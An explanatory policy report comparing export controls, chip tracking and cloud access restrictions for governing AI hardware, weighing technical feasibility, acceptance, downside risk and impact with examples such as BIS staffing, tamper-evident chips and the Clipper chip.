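# Criteria for comparing governance options for AI hardware: export controls, chip tracking and cloud access restrictions

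## Which parts of the AI hardware supply can be governed, and how?

AI hardware governance is how governments influence who builds and runs advanced artificial intelligence through the chips it needs. An AI system such as a chatbot needs large numbers of specialised processors, first for training, when it learns from data, and then for inference, when it answers users. Compute is the processing power these chips supply. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2026 it has also restricted what Chinese companies may do with such chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. Researchers have proposed that governments also track chips after sale.

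Export controls, chip tracking and cloud access restrictions place demands on different people and fail in different ways, so a comparison needs criteria that apply to all three. Technical feasibility, social acceptability, downside risk and expected impact cover most of the disputed points.

### The path of a chip

Nvidia designs AI chips such as the H100, released in 2022, and other companies manufacture them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors above 90%. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts its share of all AI computing power at a little over 60%, a wider count that includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Governments can already act at the design stage. Under the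 US rule of November 2026, some transfers of advanced chips need a licence unless the designer has official approval or authorisation, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

A factory then etches the design onto silicon. For the most advanced chips, TSMC, a Taiwanese company, nearly always owns that factory. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for the finest manufacturing processes, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues note that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that cannot buy them cannot quickly replace them. For this reason, the US controls of 2022 covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the US claims authority over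 foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, even if the goods never enter the US. This allows the US to apply its controls to a factory in Taiwan.

The next stage is packaging, which in an H100 combines one processor die with five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank). Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, and the processor logic about 13%, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Digital Today. Governments can control this memory itself, which the United States added to its export rules in December 2024. They can also regulate the specialist firms that assemble and test chips, and the rule of November 2026 places duties on those firms too.

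Server makers install the finished chips in servers, with eight per server in Nvidia's own design. US controls cover computers that contain listed chips, so a buyer can't avoid the controls by ordering servers instead of chips. At the sale, the exporter has to establish where the goods are going and apply for a licence if the controls require one for that destination or customer.

The chip ends up in a data centre, and its owner is usually a very large company. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most leading AI developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government that knows where every chip is may therefore still not know who is using it, but a few owners hold most of the records that would show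 this. Host countries also have influence at this last stage because they grant the building permits and power connections. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

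Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other ingredients of an AI system on four properties. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
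| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building. Worldwide, AI chips with the combined computing power of 15 million H100s needed over 10 gigawatts by January 2026, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Satellite images can show a large cluster's site, but not whether the machines inside are training a language model or serving web pages.

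Excludability means that the owner of a resource can keep others from using it. A chip has a finite throughput, so capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. A published algorithm can be copied by anyone at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

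Chips are also easy to quantify because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for the skill of a research team. Few firms design or make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, so a rule that binds only those firms affects most of the world's supply.

These advantages weaken as algorithms improve. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months, so the hardware needed for any fixed level of ability keeps shrinking. Some specialised systems never needed much hardware. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) replies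 that much depends on whether the concern is absolute or relative ability. A given level of capability becomes cheaper and spreads, but as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones at any moment will come from a few actors with very large clusters. If that is right, hardware measures suit risks from the systems that use the most compute and do little about small dangerous ones.

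### How regulators measure computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

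989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The same chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. Multiplying by the width therefore stops a chip from looking more powerful just because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. A data centre's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP values. The US rule on remote use applies above 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s.

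TPP omits much that affects a chip's performance, such as memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and so the same TPP, but its larger, faster memory makes it better at inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns more generally that a chip's performance in use can differ from its specifications.

TPP also measures a rate, while laws on AI models usually count the total operations used in training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. A cluster of 12 million TPP, running continuously at full 16-bit speed, would take a little over four years to complete 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model.

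### Three kinds of measure

Export controls govern the sale of chips. They require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries or users. The duty falls mainly on the seller, who at that point still has the goods and a reason to cooperate. These controls typically fail through diversion, when a lawfully sold chip is moved to a country or user for which the government gave no permission.

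Chip tracking applies to chips after they are sold. It includes any means of knowing where chips are and who holds them, from registers and inspections to signals from the chips themselves. Proposals often include location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, and attestation, in which the chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity or state. Tracking alone doesn't stop anyone from using a chip, so its value depends on what a licensing office, prosecutor or treaty partner can do with the information.

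A cloud access restriction governs who may use computing power remotely, without owning or receiving the chips. It relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a supplier to establish who its customer is, who owns the customer and what the purchase is for. For years, remote access was a gap in the American rules. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. Companies in China that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, where imports rose steeply. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) names Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The rule of November 2026 responds to that trade, and it can apply to chips that a foreign data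 centre installed earlier if their use changes.

### Four goals

The best-known goal is to deny computing power to a rival state. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the American controls are intended to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies for modernising its military. Controls meet this goal if they widen the gap in computing power between the two countries.

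Preventing misuse is a different aim, because the people to stop may be criminals or a small group inside a friendly country. Cloud providers can help by cutting off a customer whose system does harm. But one copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so controlling large clusters limits who can develop a dangerous model more than it limits who can run a stolen one.

Domestic regulators can also use training compute to decide which developers to examine. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. A US executive order set a higher threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked it. Training compute is a rough proxy for risk, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny.

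Finally, states that agree to limit some kind of AI development would need to verify that the others comply. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international chip registry and satellite imagery as partial means of doing this. Unlike denial, verification needs the other side's cooperation. The two goals can conflict, because a state cut off from foreign chips may see little reason to open its data centres to inspectors.

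### What a comparison has to state first

Because the goals differ, calling one measure better than another has no clear meaning unless the goal is named. A chip registry, for example, is near the centre of any verification plan, but it does little to deny access to chips unless someone acts on what it records.

The comparison also needs a baseline of what would happen without the measure. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that with no AI chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. An export ban looks powerful compared with unrestricted sales, but a stricter ban would change less if some licensed sales and smuggling were already taking place. The figures also depend on IFP's view that American chips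 would add to China's supply instead of displacing chips Huawei would have made, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Time matters because the amount of computing power to be governed grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that world AI compute doubles every seven months. If that continued, a tracking scheme that took two years to set up would start when world capacity was about eleven times today's, and chipmakers would have sold about nine-tenths of that capacity during those two years. Delay also gives buyers time to prepare. BIS rejected calls for a long notice period before its 2022 rules, arguing that six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

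A measure that is adequate for a cloud company may be worthless against a determined government. A cloud company with a reputation to protect will probably fill in a customer form truthfully, but a smuggler will register a shell company. A state could put a data centre underground, though Sastry and colleagues expect this to raise the cost considerably and knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way.

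### The four criteria

Technical feasibility is whether a measure can be built, run and enforced in the time available, despite attempts to evade it. Heim and colleagues describe chips that could form fast connections with only a small number of others, which would make it hard to combine thousands of them for one large training run without affecting smaller uses. The idea scores well on expected impact but failed on feasibility when they wrote, because no such chips existed.

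A measure is socially acceptable if the parties it depends on will consent or cooperate, and continue to do so. The long notice period that companies requested in 2022 would easily have met this criterion, at least with the companies, but it would have failed on expected impact if BIS was right about the stockpiling.

Downside risk is the harm a measure could do, weighted by its likelihood, whether or not the measure achieves its aim. Governments can require firms to report the location and size of their large clusters, as the 2023 executive order did. But the collected reports would be a prime target for spies, and if the regulator's security were poor, the requirement could leave everyone worse off than having no requirement at all.

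Expected impact is how much a measure would change the outcome it targets, compared with what would happen without it. A ban on selling chips to a company is feasible because the licensing system already exists. But the ban may have little effect on what the company can compute if it can rent equivalent chips abroad.

Published assessments use overlapping lists of criteria, and none is standard. Sastry and colleagues sort their concerns into unintended consequences, such as loss of privacy and concentration of power, and problems of feasibility and efficacy. The second group combines two things, although the ban on sales shows that a measure can have one without the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security weighed the military purpose of its controls against compliance costs, American technological leadership and the chance that foreign products would replace American ones. Even four separate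 criteria overlap somewhat. A chipmaker's lost sales are both a harm and the reason the chipmaker objects, so an assessor who enters them under both downside risk and social acceptability has to take care not to count the same loss twice.

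## How can one tell whether a measure is technically feasible?

A measure is technically feasible only if it meets all four conditions: the technology exists, it can withstand people trying to defeat it, it will be ready in time, and the responsible body can run it. Inspecting a data centre, for example, needs no new technology, but an agency without inspectors still can't do it.

### Does the technology exist?

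*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. Ansari collected proposals from the policy literature of 2022 to 2026 and merged those that overlapped. Seven of the mechanisms monitor how people use compute, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce limits on it. The four-point rating scale adapts technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a system in full use. Where sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari based the rating on the more cautious view.

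| Rating | Readiness level | State of the technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches |
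| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only after several parties sign cryptographically |

Some mechanisms have two ratings because they come in different versions. Checking a chip's location by software is rated near-term, while doing so with hardware that strongly resists tampering still requires research. Remote disablement, which would let a government switch off a chip after its sale, also requires technical research. It is rated politically speculative because many states would refuse to accept it, but that rating belongs under social acceptability.

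Most of the mechanisms ready today monitor compute or use administrative powers, such as refusing a licence or closing a customer's cloud account. A treaty between rivals would need stronger evidence and stronger limits, but several of the mechanisms that could provide them (on-chip counting, proof of training and off-switches) still require research. Ansari calls this a structural mismatch and treats it as the study's central finding. The mismatch is partial, since a treaty would also use in-person inspections of data centres, which are already feasible.

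The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not the judgment of an expert panel or independent reviewer. They may miss progress that chipmakers or intelligence agencies have not disclosed. They also leave out overheads such as the chip area and electricity that a mechanism uses. The ratings are inconsistent in at least one case, since the summary table lists customer checks as near-term but the discussion counts them as currently deployable.

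*Beyond Training* (2026), which applies the same scale to the governance of models already in use, explains that the top rating, "currently deployable", describes the commercial technology a mechanism is built on, not the finished mechanism. Ansari gives on-site inspection this rating, for example, but cites research on AI auditing which found that the most demanding audits aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Those audits would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware.

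Studies also use the same words for different timescales. "Near-term" means roughly two to three years in *Beyond Training* and about one year in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) avoids this problem by giving each mechanism both a feasibility grade and a range of years. Chips that reveal tampering get a high grade but are one to five years away. Basic cryptographic functions on the chip, such as signing a message, get only a medium grade but are one to three years away. Many AI chips can already sign messages, but the medium grade reflects doubt about whether the signatures would survive a determined attack. If they wouldn't, the world might need new chips.

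### Does it hold against the expected opponent?

Chipmakers developed most of the existing security features for customers who wanted them to work. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how Google uses such features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. Under an export control, the person holding the chip may be trying to defeat the feature. CNAS notes that commercial versions typically don't defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

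Ansari sorts the possible opponents into three tiers:

- Commercial companies want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, and they would mostly work through software. Chipmakers can in principle counter this with existing techniques, for example by making a chip accept only firmware (its built-in control software) that carries the maker's signature.
- Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries could also attack the hardware itself with equipment that is on general sale, though only selectively.
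- States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits. But they would have to repeat the work on each chip, which makes it implausible for thousands of them. A greater danger is that a state inserts a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, so that every chip in a production run contains it.

Signed firmware may therefore be adequate for a domestic reporting rule and inadequate for the same rule in a treaty.

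Whether a measure is technically feasible against states depends largely on whether chips must be tamper-proof or only tamper-evident. A tamper-proof chip would withstand a physical attack or disable itself in response, while a tamper-evident chip only has to show afterwards that someone attacked it. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) aimed for the higher standard. It proposed adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to AI chips, which would check compliance with agreed rules and resist tampering even by states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepted a tamper-evident enclosure for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Ansari also recommends tamper evidence and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't physically prevent a state from breaking its commitments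 but can look for evidence that it has.

The case for the lower standard is that leading AI models train on thousands of chips, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to alter many of them. Suppose it alters 1% of a stock of a million chips, and inspectors examine 300 chips at random. The chance that all 300 are intact is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors would discover the tampering about 95% of the time. If the state altered only one chip in 10,000, the same inspection would have only about a 3% chance of success. But the state would then have only 100 altered chips, far fewer than the 750 or so H100s at which the US rule on remote use begins to apply.

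This calculation assumes that every attack leaves a mark, that inspectors recognise the mark, and that they can draw their sample from the whole stock. All three assumptions are weakest when the attacker is a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that anti-tampering measures may need unusually high reliability because covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages. A government with that much to gain would look hard for an attack that leaves no trace. It could also exploit a weakness planted at the factory without breaking the seal.

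Inspectors also can't sample chips in a data centre they don't know about, or check the seals on smuggled chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates of the work they have done, and identifies undeclared clusters as a gap that these certificates leave open. Tamper-proof chips that blocked forbidden work would close the gap, because the restriction would apply wherever the chips were, but they face major technical challenges. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that tamper-evident chips also need to be paired with enforcement.

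Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for declared chips in a country that admits inspectors, but it achieves very little for chips that have disappeared into a country without inspections. CNAS attaches a similar condition, that occasional physical inspections are possible.

### Will it be ready in time?

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could make on-chip mechanisms adequately secure with 18 months to 4 years of technical work. Ansari adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment, an estimate from the same group of researchers, which brings the total to 5.5 to 8 years. If the work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

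Ansari compares this lead time with the period in which a few allied countries still dominate advanced chipmaking and could therefore require a feature in nearly all new chips. That period ends in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. A project starting in 2027 would be too late for the pessimistic scenario even at its fastest, but at its slowest it would still finish in time for the optimistic one, with only about a year to spare.

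These dates are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. The scenarios are Ansari's own, and the lead time is a single estimate, nearly three years old, which a second publication has repeated. The estimate also covers only how long the work would take the leading chip firms, not when they will begin. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured either of the designs that might serve as starting points for on-chip metering, or tested them against physical attack.

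The four years for deployment may be too long. World AI compute is growing so fast that, if every new chip had the feature, equipped chips would soon supply most of the capacity, even though owners keep old chips in service. But the old chips, apart from any that their owners retired, would together still have as much computing power as the whole world had on the day the feature went on sale. A state that needed only a fixed amount of compute could keep using them.

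Firmware changes avoid much of the delay because they don't require a new chip. CNAS suggests starting with firmware that gives exported chips an early form of operating licence, which the holder must renew to keep the chip working. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, and later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing. CNAS argues that governments could have the features built in before they decide to use them, and then respond quickly to a new threat. However, chipmakers would have to bear the design costs much earlier.

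Firmware measures can be introduced quickly but tend to be less secure. Unless a chip won't run without an update, its owner can simply refuse to install it, and a smuggler has every reason to do so. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering a chip whose owner is hostile. Other limits are in the hardware. The H100 has a protected mode that lets an outsider verify what software is running, but Ansari reports that it doesn't support work spread across several chips, so it can't be used to verify a large training run.

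*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes video surveillance and tamper-evident packaging among the ways to make tampering visible. Inspectors could add both to existing servers, but they would need access to the building, which a firmware check does not require.

### Can the responsible body run it?

BIS would run most of these measures in the United States. In July, its head told a congressional committee that enforcement resources were spread too thin and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He was asking for money, so one would expect him to stress the shortage, but the size of the request at least shows how far BIS thinks it is from adequate staffing.

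| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The total for 2026 comes from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and the enforcement figures come from Kessler. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the request would pay for 1,077 positions across the bureau. It includes 290 more enforcement agents and 38 specialised engineers. The engineers would decide on licences and give technical evidence in criminal cases.

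None of this was certain at the end of November 2026. A bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, somewhat less than the request, but Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that Congress hadn't agreed on overall spending totals for the fiscal year. Even with the money, BIS would have to find and train several hundred people.

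GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 to 585 over the 12 fiscal years to 2024. Most of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used it primarily for controls on Russia and a new office for communications technology, rather than for AI chips. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016. Without such a plan, it is hard to estimate how many staff a new chip measure would need or which other work would suffer.

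The workload is growing. The rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. According to Holland & Knight, it also abolishes a scheme under which BIS could approve data centres in advance. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that more licensed trade takes more resources to monitor, because officials have to check that buyers keep to the licence conditions. Licensing, chip tracking and cloud restrictions would all rely on the same small staff, so each could be feasible alone even if all three together are not.

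BIS already sends officials to check whether goods have reached the approved user. In fiscal year 2025, it made 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The total covers every kind of controlled good. Grunewald writes in the IAPS publication *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS has had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

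Grunewald proposes that private firms do the inspections. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, which would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. Accounting firms, testing companies and manufacturers could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. BIS could make audits a condition of the export licence, or waive the licence for buyers who accept them.

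IAPS estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. That is 840 inspections a year per million chips, or 8,400 for ten million, which is more than four times the number of checks BIS now makes on all goods. BIS could hardly do this with its own staff, but it would need only 6 to 14 people to supervise the auditors. Grunewald calls that staffing figure highly uncertain.

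The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data centre. But even if they cost ten times as much, the inspections would still be cheap, at 0.05% of the purchase price.

The detection rate is harder to trust, because it depends on auditors who look carefully and report what they find. Under this scheme, the inspected company chooses and pays the auditor, who is therefore tempted to be lenient. BIS penalties and accreditation would counteract this, but only if BIS checks some of the auditors' work itself. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) raises a related problem with compliance audits that rely on a company's statements about itself. Someone who intends to divert goods will not admit it, so the auditor needs independent information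 to check the answers. Random visits to count machines are better in this respect than questionnaires, but the host country must let the auditors in.

The accreditation system didn't exist as of July 2026. Avellar still considers private help the most viable approach for now, arguing that even the full $450 million would not close BIS's resource gap.

### When an evadable check is still worthwhile

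Avellar argues that a check is useful if it makes evasion harder, and that measures shouldn't have to be impossible to evade. Few would meet that standard. The report's proposals include video inspections, which someone could stage, and screening customers before export, which can't detect what they do later.

Whether a check deters smuggling depends on how the cost of evading it compares with the profit. If a smuggler makes $5,000 on each chip, a check that costs $1,000 per chip to evade leaves most of the profit, while one that costs $6,000 removes it. The cost per chip also depends on whether the smuggler has to pay again for every chip. A method that costs $1 million to develop but works on 10,000 chips costs only $100 per chip, so the check will deter almost nobody. This is a serious weakness of software checks, because a flaw in one chip may be present in all chips of the same type.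 Physical seals are less exposed to this problem because a smuggler has to defeat them one at a time.

A state may be willing to pay far more than the market price for chips, so costs that would ruin a smuggler may not deter it. These costs still have some effect, because money spent on evasion can't buy more chips, but how much depends on the state's budget and on what else it could buy.

A weak check can also do harm if officials rely on it too much. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined opponents can create a false sense of security and delay the development of better ones. Avellar would reduce this risk by running an automated location check all the time and following up anomalies with a video or on-site inspection. This uses scarce inspectors well as long as evasion tends to produce anomalies. If a smuggler can make the location check look normal, the inspectors will go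 elsewhere, so some random visits would still be needed to find the missing chips.

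## Who has to accept a measure, and how can acceptance be judged?

A government needs different people's consent at different times. To adopt a measure, it needs approval from lawmakers or officials with the legal power to act. To make the measure work, it needs companies, and often foreign governments, to comply. To keep the measure in place, the government needs enough support for it to survive a new president, a trade negotiation or a lobbying campaign.

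A measure can have one kind of acceptance without the others. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have tightened controls on advanced chips and trained models. Four months later, under President Trump, BIS announced it was withdrawing the rule. The officials who adopted the rule had the authority to do so, but they couldn't bind their successors.

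### Whose cooperation matters

| Group | What it can block or weaken | What shows its view |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | New laws and enforcement budgets | Votes, amendments, and what leaders allow into larger bills |
| President and agencies | Signature of laws, rules, licences, prosecutions | Rules issued, licences granted, pressure on Congress |
| Chipmakers | Changes to chips, sales records | Lobbying, consultation replies, product changes |
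| Cloud firms | Customer checks, usage records | Consultation replies, contracts, customers refused |
| Buyers | Purchases, installation of updates | Orders, and switches to other suppliers |
| Allied and transit states | Matching controls, inspections, customs data | Laws, official statements, permission for inspectors |
| The targeted state | Inspections on its territory, imports, trade in other goods | Regulators' actions, import rules, state media |
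| Civil liberties groups | Measures open to challenge in court or in public | Lawsuits, campaigns, consultation replies |
| The public | The re-election of politicians who back a measure | Polls and elections |

Not every measure needs acceptance from every group. The United States can refuse to sell chips to China without China's consent, but a treaty that relies on inspections in Chinese data centres can't start without it. Cloud firms' acceptance matters little for a sales ban but is essential for a rule on remote access, because they hold the customer records.

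Evidence of a group's view is more convincing when it involved some sacrifice by the group. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the attitude of the big American AI developers as encouraging. They had signed voluntary safety commitments, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for an international agency to verify the use of compute. These statements required very little sacrifice from the companies. The paper also describes a more revealing case from 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple help it open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand in court, and the FBI paid a private firm to break into the phone before the judge could hear the dispute. The case therefore left open whether the government can compel such help, and a chipmaker could raise the question again.

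A company's silence on a measure doesn't show that it accepts it, because trade associations can object on their members' behalf. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed nor endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby group, complained in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill's tracking requirements were burdensome.

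A vote in Congress doesn't always show what legislators think of a measure. Congressional leaders often attach a controversial bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Members then vote on the whole package, so a large majority wouldn't show how many of them support the chip provisions. The few leaders and committee chairs who choose what goes into the bill make the real decision.

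Groups that can't block a measure can often still change it. The MATCH Act, a bill on exports of chipmaking equipment, would originally have barred firms such as ASML from servicing certain machines already installed in China. According to a December 2026 report by the journalist Maggie Eastland, the latest version would let them do so with US permission. It also provides for negotiations with allied governments before the US imposes its rules on their companies. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so it had good reason to want the change. An assessment that records only whether a group accepts a measure would leave out the changes made to win that acceptance.

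Allied governments may also doubt American motives. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which said that President Biden's executive order on AI helped reinforce American dominance by slowing foreign development. Bernabei and colleagues also expect newer AI powers, such as Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, to hesitate over any US-led scheme that might hold back their own industries.

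CSIS fears that foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers if American chips have built-in tracking. As a parallel, it cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly over concerns about US control through its software. Cost and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a part, so it is unclear how much the software concerns mattered. Buyers can switch only if another supplier sells a comparable product. Given Nvidia's dominance, many customers would probably complain but keep buying, at least until a rival caught up.

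Purchases can also be an ambiguous sign of acceptance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. An assessor can't tell from the shipping figure alone whether this reflects reluctance in Beijing, conditions that the buyers disliked or delays at the companies.

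### The Clipper chip

Opponents of chip tracking often cite the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s. In 1992 AT&T released the TSD-3600, a telephone that encrypted calls, and officials feared that such devices would end wiretapping. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the Clipper chip to replace the phone's encryption chip. It gave stronger encryption, with 80-bit keys instead of 56-bit ones, but the government kept the means to decrypt a call if it had approval for a wiretap, an arrangement known as key escrow. Two agencies each held part of the key database, so neither could decrypt a call alone.

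The government announced the technology as a proposed standard in July 1993 and asked for comments. According to the Federal Register notice (1994), 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals replied. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that nearly all the replies from industry and individuals opposed the standard. It responded that many critics had misunderstood or disbelieved the assurance that use would be voluntary. NIST recommended the standard anyway, and the Secretary of Commerce approved it in February 1994.

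The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected 225 of the 298 replies from industry and individuals, or about three-quarters. Replies gathered by a campaign show that some people care a great deal, but not how many others agree.

Buyers were as unenthusiastic as the critics. AT&T put the chip into all its TSD-3600 phones and recalled those it had already sold, but no other commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. The government had enough consent to adopt the standard but got almost none of the cooperation it needed to make the standard useful.

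Distrust was only one cause of the phone's poor sales. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T at the time, found that users could bypass the escrow. Each chip sent a data field with the call that allowed the agencies to recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum guarded this field against forgery. Only 65,536 checksums are possible, so a user could try random fields until one passed, then use the NSA's encryption without letting the agencies recover the key. In the National Academies' *Session 3. Security Risks of Architectures for Enabling Government Access to Plaintext*, Blaze describes this flaw as fairly minor and possible to patch. He puts more weight on the cost of special hardware for a job software could do cheaply, the secret algorithm, and the danger of a central key database. Blaze is a long-standing critic of such schemes, but his explanation fits the poor sales at least as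 well as a purely political one.

Nvidia and Chinese state media have both cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls it a policy and technical failure and argues that built-in controls would destroy trust in American technology. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) cites it as an early case of US surveillance through hardware. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad, and Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American ones, so both would have reason to make the comparison even if it were a poor one.

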